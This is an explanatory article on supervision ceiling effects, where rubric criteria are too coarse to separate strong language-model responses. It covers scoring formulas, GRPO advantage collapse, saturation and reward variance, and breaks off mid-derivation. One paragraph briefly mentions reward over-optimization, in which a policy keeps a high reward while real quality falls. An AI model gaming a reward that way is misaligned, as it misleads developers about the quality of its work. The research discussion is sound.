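# Supervision ceiling effects: when grading criteria are too coarse to separate strong model responses

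## How written criteria become scores

A supervision ceiling effect occurs when the written criteria for a task are too coarse to separate good responses from excellent ones. Both satisfy the criteria, so both score at or near the top. The scores then can't be used to rank the large language models that wrote the responses, and they provide little signal for training.

The problem arises mainly in open-ended tasks. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often grade a response by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. A question about a symptom, or a request to improve a cover letter, has no single correct answer. For such tasks, developers have often asked people which of two responses they prefer, then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points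 out that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Having a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 is simpler, but a single number gives little idea of what the response got right or wrong.

A rubric breaks that judgment into a list of written criteria, usually weighted, each of which is one checkable requirement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to educational measurement. Some rubrics grade each criterion on a scale, but many use yes-or-no requirements. Experts can write the criteria, as 262 physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Language models can also write them, at much lower cost. Gunjal and colleagues had a model use a reference answer to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question.

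The judge is the language model that decides whether a response meets each criterion. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Its judge receives the conversation and a single criterion, and must give a short explanation and a verdict. Under the judge's instructions, a response must meet every requirement in a criterion, but need not include every example listed after "such as". On a sample of 940 criteria, a judge with 30 billion parameters agreed well with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A judge with 7 billion parameters reached only 0.58.

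### The formula and an example

The usual score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the sum of all the weights:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,c_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the response, $k$ is the number of criteria and $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. $c_i(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. With positive weights, the score lies between 0 and 1 whatever the length of the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) all use this formula.

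Some rubrics include penalties for particular errors. Li and colleagues left penalties out because a model they trained on positive criteria alone did better on HealthBench (66.2 against 63.2). They attribute this result to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which worked better in their experiments than adding up scores for the individual criteria.

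In one question from the RubricHub dataset, a patient asks why their right foot turns red, without pain, when both feet are on the floor. The patient had surgery on the right ankle, recently came out of a cast and will soon start physical therapy. One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues tested can be used with any question. Its four criteria require a response to be correct, complete, concise and practically helpful. Adding a fifth criterion on safety and giving each criterion a weight of 1 makes a simple rubric for the patient's question.

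A response that rambles for two pages but is otherwise sound meets four of the five criteria and scores 4/5, or 0.8. Weights change how much each failure lowers the score. If correctness had a weight of 3, the weights would sum to 7, and the rambling response would score 6/7, or 0.86. A concise response whose only flaw was a factual error would score 4/7, or 0.57.

Now consider two better answers, both made up for illustration.

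> **Answer A.** After surgery and weeks in a cast, blood tends to collect in the foot when you lower it, and the skin turns red. This is common and usually improves as you start moving again. Raise your leg when you rest. Mention the color to your surgeon at your next visit, or sooner if it gets worse.

> **Answer B.** After surgery and weeks in a cast, blood tends to collect in the foot when you lower it, partly because the calf muscles that help pump it back up have weakened. This is common and usually improves with therapy. Raising your leg when you rest can help, and your surgeon should know about the color. You need urgent care if your calf becomes tender, the leg swells quickly, the foot turns cold, pale or blue, or you develop a fever, because these can be signs of a clot, poor blood supply or an infection.

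| Criterion (weight 1 each) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The information is correct | 1 | 1 |
| The response answers all essential parts of the question | 1 | 1 |
| The response is concise | 1 | 1 |
| The response gives practical help | 1 | 1 |
| The response recommends nothing harmful and refers the patient to a doctor | 1 | 1 |
| **Score with five criteria** | **5/5 = 1.00** | **5/5 = 1.00** |
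| *Added:* the response lists specific warning signs that call for urgent care | 0 | 1 |
| **Score with six criteria** | **5/6 = 0.83** | **6/6 = 1.00** |

Answer A is good because it explains the redness and gives sensible advice, so a fair judge has to accept it on all five generic criteria. Answer B is better because it tells the patient which changes in the leg are an emergency, which someone who has just spent weeks in a cast needs to know. The five criteria give no credit for that. Changing their weights would not help, because a response that meets every criterion gets full marks whatever the weights are.

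The sixth criterion is shortened from one in Li and colleagues' rubric for this question, where it carries 10 points, the highest weight their format allows. It separates the two answers by lowering the score of answer A, even though the answer itself is unchanged. A score can therefore be interpreted only relative to the rubric used, and 0.83 on the longer list is no worse a result than 1.00 on the shorter one.

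The yes-or-no format causes part of the coarseness. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe binary checklists as easy to add up but coarse. Five criteria of equal weight allow only six scores, and a response that barely meets a criterion gets the same credit as one that meets it superbly. The wording causes the rest. Almost any competent answer to the patient's question will meet "The information is correct," but a competent answer can easily miss the criterion about warning signs.

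### What the scores are for

Researchers compare models by scoring each model's responses to the same questions against a rubric and averaging the scores. Li and colleagues, for example, report 69.3 out of 100 on HealthBench for a model they trained, against 67.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Such comparisons only work while the better model scores below the maximum. If every answer from both models had met every criterion, both would have scored 100, even if one model's answers were better.

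The same number can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes responses, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model this way on medical questions. Their best version, which used a separate rubric for each question, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a version rewarded with a judge's direct 1-to-10 rating. The version with the four generic criteria did worse than those with question-specific rubrics. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and the mistakes that responses to it commonly make. This result is consistent with a ceiling effect but does not demonstrate one, since a rubric can also reward the wrong things long before scores reach the top.

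Many of these projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each question, the policy writes several responses, which together form a rollout group. Gunjal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used groups of sixteen. After the judge has scored the responses, the algorithm works out an advantage for each one. In the standard form, which *SVoT* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, sets out, this is the response's reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

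$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it learns only from differences within the group.

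Suppose a group of four contains two responses like answer A and two like answer B. With six criteria, the rewards are 0.83, 0.83, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so the A-type responses get an advantage of −1 and the B-type responses get +1, and the policy learns to mention warning signs. With five criteria, all four rewards equal the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes the same outcome for tasks with a checkable answer, where the rewards produce no update if every response in a group succeeds or every one fails.

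### Ceiling effects in tests and in rubrics

A ceiling effect occurs when many test-takers score at or near the maximum, so the test cannot distinguish among the strongest. An exam on which half the class gets full marks can still show who passed, but it cannot rank the top half. *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait* (2026), a study from outside AI, measured the results of security training with a four-item test. In the group whose training matched their personality, every participant scored either 30 or 40, and the variance of the scores was about a quarter of that in the comparison group. The study concluded that the test understated the benefit of the matched training. The test also could not separate participants with shallow familiarity from those who understood the material well.

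The five-criterion rubric has the same limits. Five out of five is still a reasonable pass mark for an answer to the patient's question, and a developer who only wants to screen out bad answers may not need a finer rubric. But a rubric used as a reward differs from an exam because training pushes the policy toward whatever meets the criteria, so scores climb toward the ceiling if training works.

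The phrase "supervision ceiling effect" seems to come from Li and colleagues, who used it in January 2026 to describe what happens when rubrics rely on coarse criteria. To address the problem, they generated harder criteria automatically. The phrase also appears in the version of *RubricHub* published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in September 2025, before it was named. They were studying reward over-optimization, in which a policy's reward stays high while the real quality of its responses gets worse, and they traced it to the "inability to reliably distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones". They call the region of these rare, excellent responses the high-reward tail. They refined their rubrics by comparing strong responses with each other.

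One of their examples is a real tie like the one between answers A and B. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two answers to a question about a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Both correctly identified a cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, but no criterion covered imaging. Both lost two points for leaving out a medical disclaimer, so strong responses can tie this way without reaching the maximum score.

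Other researchers describe much the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe a "high-reward discrimination bottleneck", in which yes-or-no criteria separate poor responses from acceptable ones well enough but are less able to separate good from excellent ones. *Open Rubric System* (2026) refers to a "discriminability ceiling" and attributes it to scoring each response on its own. On that view, the wording of the criteria is only part of the problem, since a judge who read answers A and B side by side might notice the warning signs even with a generic rubric.

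A supervision ceiling effect can occur even when the work is easy to follow. Most nurses could say which of the two answers about the red foot is better and why, and someone could then add that reason to the rubric. A separate, better-known problem, often studied under the name scalable oversight, arises when a model produces work that its human supervisors cannot follow, such as a very long proof or a large and unfamiliar body of code. They may then have no way to tell whether the work is good. The two problems overlap only when nobody available to write the rubric can tell what makes the better response better.

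## Why generic criteria stop separating responses as models improve

A criterion separates two responses only if one meets it and the other doesn't. How often that happens depends on the criterion's pass rate, the share of responses that meet it. If the pass rate is $p$ and the responses are independent, the chance that the first passes and the second fails is $p(1-p)$. The reverse is equally likely, so the chance that the two differ is

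$$2p(1-p)$$

If two responses each have an independent probability p of passing a criterion, the chance that only one of them passes is 2p(1 − p). This chance is 0.50 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.18 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. A rise in the pass rate from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore removes almost nine-tenths of the remaining differences.

As pass rates rise, a criterion is more likely to keep separating responses in larger groups, because a single failure is enough to create a difference. In a group of eight, the chance that every response passes is 0.43 at a pass rate of 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.99. In a group of sixteen, the chances are 0.19 and 0.85 at the same pass rates.

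The formula overstates how often two responses differ if $p$ is an average over many questions. Suppose a model's responses always meet the criterion "The information is correct" on 90 questions out of 100 and never meet it on the other ten. The average pass rate is 0.9, yet two responses to the same question never differ on this criterion. Variation between questions can only lower the share of pairs that differ, so 0.18 is an upper limit. This matters for training with GRPO, which compares responses to the same question.

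### Wording that fits every competent answer

Pass rates rise first on criteria that describe what all competent answers share, such as accuracy and clarity. Li and colleagues contrast the check "Is the code correct?" with a check for whether the code handles an edge case in time proportional to input size. A slow program can pass the first check and fail the second.

Generic criteria often come from writing the rubric before seeing any answers. Li and colleagues warn that a model that sees only the question tends to write criteria that are generic or unrelated to real answers. With no answers to compare, it can list little beyond what every answer should contain.

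Comparing answers helps in writing criteria, but those answers may soon be out of date. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. For each request, they built the starting rubric by comparing eight scripts the model wrote before training. Those criteria captured how weak scripts differed, and better scripts may differ in other ways.

In one example, the judge gave all eight scripts full credit for including the elements the user asked for. The judge then rescored the same scripts on whether the plot explained its events. One script kept full credit because its final reveal accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

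A criterion can be general and still separate strong responses. Tian and colleagues also graded seven large models on the same twelve criteria for every request. For 2D animation, the models all scored between 98.3 and 99.8 out of 100 on "grounded elaboration," which measures whether a script makes relevant additions that don't contradict the request. On "requirement coverage," they ranged from 36.9 to 99.8. Both criteria apply to any script, but to grade coverage, the judge has to check the script against the details of the request, which some models missed.

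Specific wording also does not guarantee better training. A fixed rubric of six criteria, shared by all requests for one type of video, led to an average score of 72.8, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics written for each request. Generic criteria did worse in the medical results of Gunjal and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that Tian and colleagues made the shared rubrics by summarizing the specific ones, which may have preserved the most useful criteria. Wording is therefore only a rough guide to whether a criterion will separate strong responses, and the pass rate is a more direct one.

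### What adding up and averaging lose

Even if the judge finds a difference between two answers, they can get the same total. On the six-criterion rubric for the patient with the red foot, answer A omits the warning signs and scores 5/6. A longer version of answer B includes them but fails the criterion for concision, so it also scores 5/6. Most patients would be safer with the longer answer. With ten criteria of equal weight, there are 1,024 possible patterns of met and unmet criteria but only eleven possible totals.

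The table shows how much this matters at different pass rates. It assumes five independent criteria with equal weights and the same pass rate. The last column is the tie rate, the share of pairs that get the same score.

| Pass rate of each criterion | Chance that two responses differ on one criterion | Chance that they meet exactly the same criteria | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
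| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

At a pass rate of 0.5, most ties are between responses that meet different criteria but reach the same total, so keeping the verdict on each criterion would recover a lot of information. At 0.99, nearly all ties are between responses that meet exactly the same criteria, so keeping the separate verdicts would recover very little.

Averaging also reduces the spread of scores. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sorted the criteria in HealthBench into five categories, such as accuracy and completeness. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the combined score varies less than the score in any single category. In the simplest case, $M$ categories have equal weight, each has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the combined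 score is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With five equally variable categories and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the variance of the average score is 0.6 times the variance of one category. The average varies less because a response that scores unusually high in one category often scores lower in another, which partly offsets the high score.

To check this, Lan and colleagues had a model with four billion parameters write sixteen responses to each HealthBench prompt, without training it. A larger model judged the responses. They calculated the variance within each group of sixteen, then averaged over prompts:

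| Score | Average variance within a group |
|---|---|
| All criteria combined | 0.10 |
| Communication quality | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 |
| Completeness | 0.18 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 |
| Context awareness | 0.20 |

Lan and colleagues argue that the lower variance weakens the training signal, but the table doesn't establish that. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if averaging only halved every difference between rewards, the advantages would stay the same. A category also contains fewer criteria than the whole rubric, so its score moves in larger steps and would vary more for that reason alone.

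The training results are better evidence that combining categories makes training less effective. Models trained on one category at a time beat models trained on the combined score at all four sizes tested, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gain might come from practicing one skill at a time rather than from higher variance. The experiment also provides little evidence about ceilings in particular, because a variance of 0.10 is large for scores between 0 and 1, which means the responses were far from uniformly excellent.

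### Scales with no room at the top

Graded scales have more levels than yes or no, but they still can't separate responses that reach the top level. A response that fully meets a criterion and a brilliant one both get 2 out of 2.

Longer scales don't necessarily help, because judges may use only the upper part. Tian and colleagues tested their small model on two public benchmarks for other kinds of text:

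| Training | BiGGen Bench (1 to 5) | WritingBench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 4.04 | 8.22 |
| Fixed rubrics | 4.15 | 8.26 |
| Rubrics updated during training | 4.26 | 8.34 |

Before this training, the model was already about four-fifths of the way up the WritingBench scale. Better models, including ones hundreds of times larger, can score at most 1.78 points higher. Training with updated rubrics changed the score by only 0.12 points.

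These averages don't show how many individual responses got full marks. The judge may avoid low scores, leaving the low end of the scale unused. Adding levels would then help little unless the description of the top level also became more demanding.

### When only some criteria run out

A criterion is saturated when every response under comparison fully satisfies it, so that it no longer affects their order. The criteria in a rubric rarely all become saturated at once. More commonly, some are saturated while others still distinguish between responses, which Tian and colleagues call partial saturation.

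They recorded when each of the initial criteria first saturated, meaning that it gave all eight scripts in a group full credit. The share of criteria that had saturated rose throughout training, and rose faster toward the end. Some rise was inevitable, because a criterion stays in the count once it has saturated. The acceleration is more informative, because training went through the requests twice and a criterion that saturated in the first pass could not count again in the second. If the model had not improved, the curve should have flattened.

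Saturation was frequent but usually affected only a few criteria per group. In the best-performing version of the method, at least one criterion saturated in about 3,300 of roughly 10,700 groups (31%). The rubrics had three to eight criteria, and only 6% of the affected groups had more than three saturated. In another version, which could replace up to three saturated criteria at a time, the average was 1.6. Because these runs replaced saturated criteria as they went, a fixed rubric would probably have saturated more often.

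A saturated criterion can also start separating responses again. Tian and colleagues took 940 cases in which criteria had saturated during the first pass through the requests, and had the model write eight new scripts for each. All eight fully met the old criteria in only 56% of cases at the end of that pass and 66% at the end of training. In the other cases, at least one new script fell short on a criterion that had previously saturated.

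Small groups make saturation look more common than it is. When Tian and colleagues looked at only four of the eight scripts, they found false saturation 13% of the time, meaning that all four had full marks but at least one of the others did not. With six scripts, the rate was 5%.

The average score can hide this, as it did for the two tied answers about the blood clot. If every response meets four of five criteria and none meets the fifth, they all score 0.8, and the rubric appears to leave room for higher scores.

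### Rubrics that are too strict

The pair formula is symmetric, so a criterion that only 1% of responses meet separates as few pairs as one that 99% meet. If every response fails every criterion, they all tie at the lowest score.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fixed rubric may be too strict for a model early in training, when all its responses score low, and too easy later on. The paper gives this as motivation for its method and does not measure it directly. Results from Tian and colleagues show a similar contrast, but between different models. When they trained their small model to imitate reference scripts, more than 80% of its scripts scored zero on requirement coverage. GPT-5 scored 99.6 out of 100 on the same criterion for 2D animation. The criterion could not separate most of either model's scripts, because it was too hard for the small model and too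 easy for GPT-5.

Benchmarks can also have a floor. In results OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025, the older model GPT-4o scored 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a version of the benchmark with harder conversations, so a weaker model could not have scored lower.

But a criterion that every response fails is more useful than one that every response meets. It may describe something the model has yet to learn, and it will begin to separate responses as soon as a few of them succeed. Tian and colleagues therefore left such criteria in the rubric and replaced only the saturated ones. However, every response may also fail a criterion because it is unreasonable or because the judge misreads it, and such a criterion won't become useful as the model improves.

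### Where current models stand

Leading models score near the maximum on some rubric benchmarks and well below it on others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares five of the company's models on four versions of HealthBench. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are adjusted for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria.

| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
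|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.1 | 95.6 | 0.5 |
| HealthBench | 55.8 | 58.3 | 2.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 36.6 | 5.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 64.7 | 12.9 |

HealthBench Consensus shows the clearest ceiling effect. It covers 34 important aspects of model behavior that physicians agreed on, according to the benchmark's abstract as quoted in LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus*. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the other three versions but 0.1 points below the older GPT-5.5 on this one. The scores have also barely changed in a year. In the 2025 results, GPT-5's reasoning model scored 95.7 and its smaller "mini" version scored 96.5, although the larger model did better on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard.

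The original HealthBench is harder to interpret. OpenAI believes it is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the strongest models, even though they get less than 60% of the points. A noise ceiling is the level at which the remaining differences in score mostly reflect chance or flaws in the test. As evidence, OpenAI reports that in its internal testing, gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other evaluations much better than gains on the original did. The system card doesn't include those results or an estimate of the noise.

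The five scores depend heavily on the length adjustment. GPT-6 Astra leads with 58.3 when the adjustment is applied, but without it scores 56.9, behind GPT-5.5 at 58.4. Models can score higher than 58, since GPT-5 and the model that Li and colleagues trained both scored about ten points more. Some of that gap may come from longer answers, since the five newer models' answers averaged only about 1,800 to 2,300 characters.

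Models still score well below the maximum on HealthBench Hard, and HealthBench Professional, which tests clinicians' tasks, still separates them well. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists HealthBench Professional scores from the benchmark's launch in April 2026: 48.1 for the standard version of GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, and 43.7 for answers by physicians with unlimited time. The benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, which helps keep scores down. Even so, the best score for a standard OpenAI model rose by almost 17 points in five months. At that pace, scores would be close to the maximum within a year.

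Professional Reasoning Bench, or PRBench, also left a lot of room for higher scores when it came out in November 2025. *PRBench* (2025) introduced 1,100 tasks in finance and law with 19,356 criteria, about 18 per task. According to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and +10, so a response loses points for harmful or incorrect advice. The best model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hardest half of the tasks, the top scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Today's models probably score higher.

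Scale AI also described a large "mid-pack" of models below the leaders, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their scores were similar but well short of the maximum, so similar scores alone are not enough to diagnose a ceiling effect. The models may have been about equally good.

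## What a saturated rubric does to training

When every response in a rollout group gets full marks, GRPO learns nothing from the group. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this failure, known as advantage collapse, in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. In practice, the algorithm adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, so a tied group produces advantages of zero and training continues. Loss and accuracy curves look stable, so developers can miss the problem.

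The policy may still change a little, because many training setups penalize it for moving away from its starting model, and that penalty applies even when every advantage is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 math problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. On those problems, the penalty rather than the reward drove the updates.

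### How quickly full marks take over

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and each response meets each one independently with probability $p$. A response gets full marks with probability $p^{10}$, and all eight responses in a group do so with probability $p^{80}$.

| Pass rate of each criterion | One response gets full marks | All eight get full marks | Exactly one of the eight falls short |
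|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1.7% | 9% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 67% | 28% |

When the pass rate rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the average reward rises by 0.04, but the share of collapsed groups goes from about one in sixty to almost half. A developer who watches only the average reward would see steady progress. Responses in real groups probably tie more often than the table suggests, because a response that meets one criterion is more likely to meet the others, and some questions are easier than others.

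### How often groups collapse

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured collapse under a rubric reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model alternately as the policy and as the rubric writer, in phases of fixed length, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the judge. To measure collapse, they tested the same 100 prompts at five points in training and counted the groups in which all rewards were equal.

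| Training step | Collapsed groups | Rubrics in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

The model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training. That fits a loss of signal, but the evidence is weak. With 100 prompts, the jump from 29% to 44% is only about twice its standard error, and no later checkpoint shows whether it lasted. Badly formatted rubrics may also have caused some of the ties at step 1,000, although more rubrics were invalid at step 200, when fewer groups collapsed.

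An appendix to the same paper reports where ties occurred in a separate run of RACE, a method that switches to improving the rubrics when rewards saturate. Of 32,653 rollout groups, 24.5% collapsed. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the collapsed groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. Chen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that groups collapse because every response meets all the criteria, and almost never because every response fails them.

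The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Their judge gave each response one overall score for the whole rubric, so a tie at 0.8 could mean that all eight responses had the same flaw. Across the whole run, every response scored at least 0.8 in 75% of all groups, tied or not. The average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064 even though the collapse rate did not rise, so scores within the untied groups were getting closer together.

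Two other projects saw rewards bunch near the top. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trained models to operate phone apps and found that, after training, groups with little spread in reward had averages clustered near 1. *QUEST* (2026), which developed a research agent, first graded reports against rubrics with three levels per criterion, and about half the scores came out near 1. The paper suggests that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare the reports with. When the judge instead compared each report with one by a stronger model, the agent lost nearly every time, so the scores collapsed to zero.

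Collapse is at least as common in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but in many collapsed groups every answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 math problems with known solve rates and estimated a collapse rate of 44% for groups of eight. In their own training runs, He and colleagues measured rates of 28% to 45%. Across 245 runs, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy, but the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, any of which could affect both collapse and accuracy.

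### When one response falls just short

Groups that only just avoid a tie have a different problem. Suppose seven responses score 1.0 and the eighth misses one criterion out of ten and scores 0.9. The mean is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the eighth response gets an advantage of

$$\frac{0.9-0.9875}{0.033}\approx-2.65$$

and the other seven get about +0.38 each. In a group split evenly between two scores, the advantages are only +1 and −1.

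The size of the gap makes no difference. If the eighth response had scored 0.99 or 0, its advantage would still be −2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks or grows in step with the gap. In general, one odd response in a group of $G$ gets $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −3.87 in a group of sixteen. (Some software calculates the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which gives −2.47 for a group of eight.)

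The missing tenth of a point may be a judging error. Suppose all eight responses meet all ten criteria, but the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria. The apparent pass rate is then 0.99, and 55% of groups contain a difference in reward, even though the responses in them are equally good by the rubric. In most of these groups only one response is marked down, and training pushes the policy away from it at full strength.

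Several papers describe this amplification. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the right update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) considers how often noise gives an advantage the wrong sign. In a group of eight, the advantage of a response one standard deviation above the group's true mean would have the right sign about 86% of the time if judging errors were normally distributed and as large as the true spread. If the errors were three times as large, the figure would drop to 64%.

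The damage varies in practice. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a model recommended lists of items and received a reward based on how many people had named each item. Dividing by the standard deviation could give a hit on an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as a hit on an item named by all 40. The paper describes this amplification as a worst case. One training run with this scaling broke down after about 850 steps, but another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally.

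One remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage, so a gap of 0.1 counts for a tenth as much as a gap of 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this for groups that split seven to one, where division inflates the advantages most. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when rewards were finely graded but noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

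The whole group's pull on the policy is less extreme than the single figure of −2.65 suggests. Bay and Yearick show that when rewards take two values and $k$ of the $G$ responses have the higher one, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores. When a group has only two distinct scores, the size of the update is therefore proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses with the higher score, regardless of the gap between the scores. This value is 0.33 for a group split seven to one and 0.50 for an even split. Other things being equal, a group with seven scores of 1 and one of 0.9 moves the policy about two-thirds as far as a group in which half the responses score 1 and half score 0. Under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, it would move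 the policy only 4% as far.

Dr. GRPO also makes the update smaller when the score difference is real. If only the eighth response leaves out the warning signs of a blood clot, the model learns too little from that omission. In simulated training on 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps when small score differences reflect real differences in quality, but a nearly saturated rubric gives little evidence that they do.

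### Why small differences slow learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same trade-off for reward models. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Reward variance is how widely its rewards spread over the responses that the policy is likely to write. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no variance if the gaps between its scores are tiny.

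They prove that low variance makes learning slow, however accurate the reward is. The time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time, because a language model improves by following the slope of its expected reward, and the slope flattens when likely responses all get similar rewards. They also show that the slope can't quickly steepen again, because the quantities that govern how it changes shrink too.

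To test the theory, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, treating a strong reward model's scores as the truth. One reward kept the true ranking of every pair but squeezed the scores together, which gave it a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The policy improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward than with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement, while accuracy had a negative correlation. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of them built to have low variance.

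Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the less accurate rewards, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted early improvement, with a correlation of 0.94.

When a rubric gives many strong responses the same score, ties between responses of different quality count as ranking errors and add nothing to the reward variance. The theory also explains why a rubric can stop working without anyone changing it. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward with high variance for one policy can have low variance for another, so a rubric that gives a weak model's answers widely varying scores may barely separate the same model's answers after training.

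The proof does not include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences and can offset some of the slowdown. With a nearly saturated rubric, a developer therefore has to choose between slow learning without the division and learning from noise with it, and neither option helps when scores are exactly tied.

### Why errors among the best responses cost most

Reward variance affects how fast a policy learns. Zhang and colleagues asked where it ends up, and which errors in the reward do the most harm. They considered training that balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy under that trade-off has a known form:

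$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_0$. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has moved, in units called nats.

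Theorem 1 of the paper treats the true quality of the starting model's responses as evenly spread between 0 and 1. Quality then works like a percentile, and a policy's average quality equals its win rate, the chance that one of its responses beats a random response from the starting model. A function $f$ turns true quality into the reward that training uses. If those rewards are also evenly spread between 0 and 1, the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, and the win rate is

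$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)}$$

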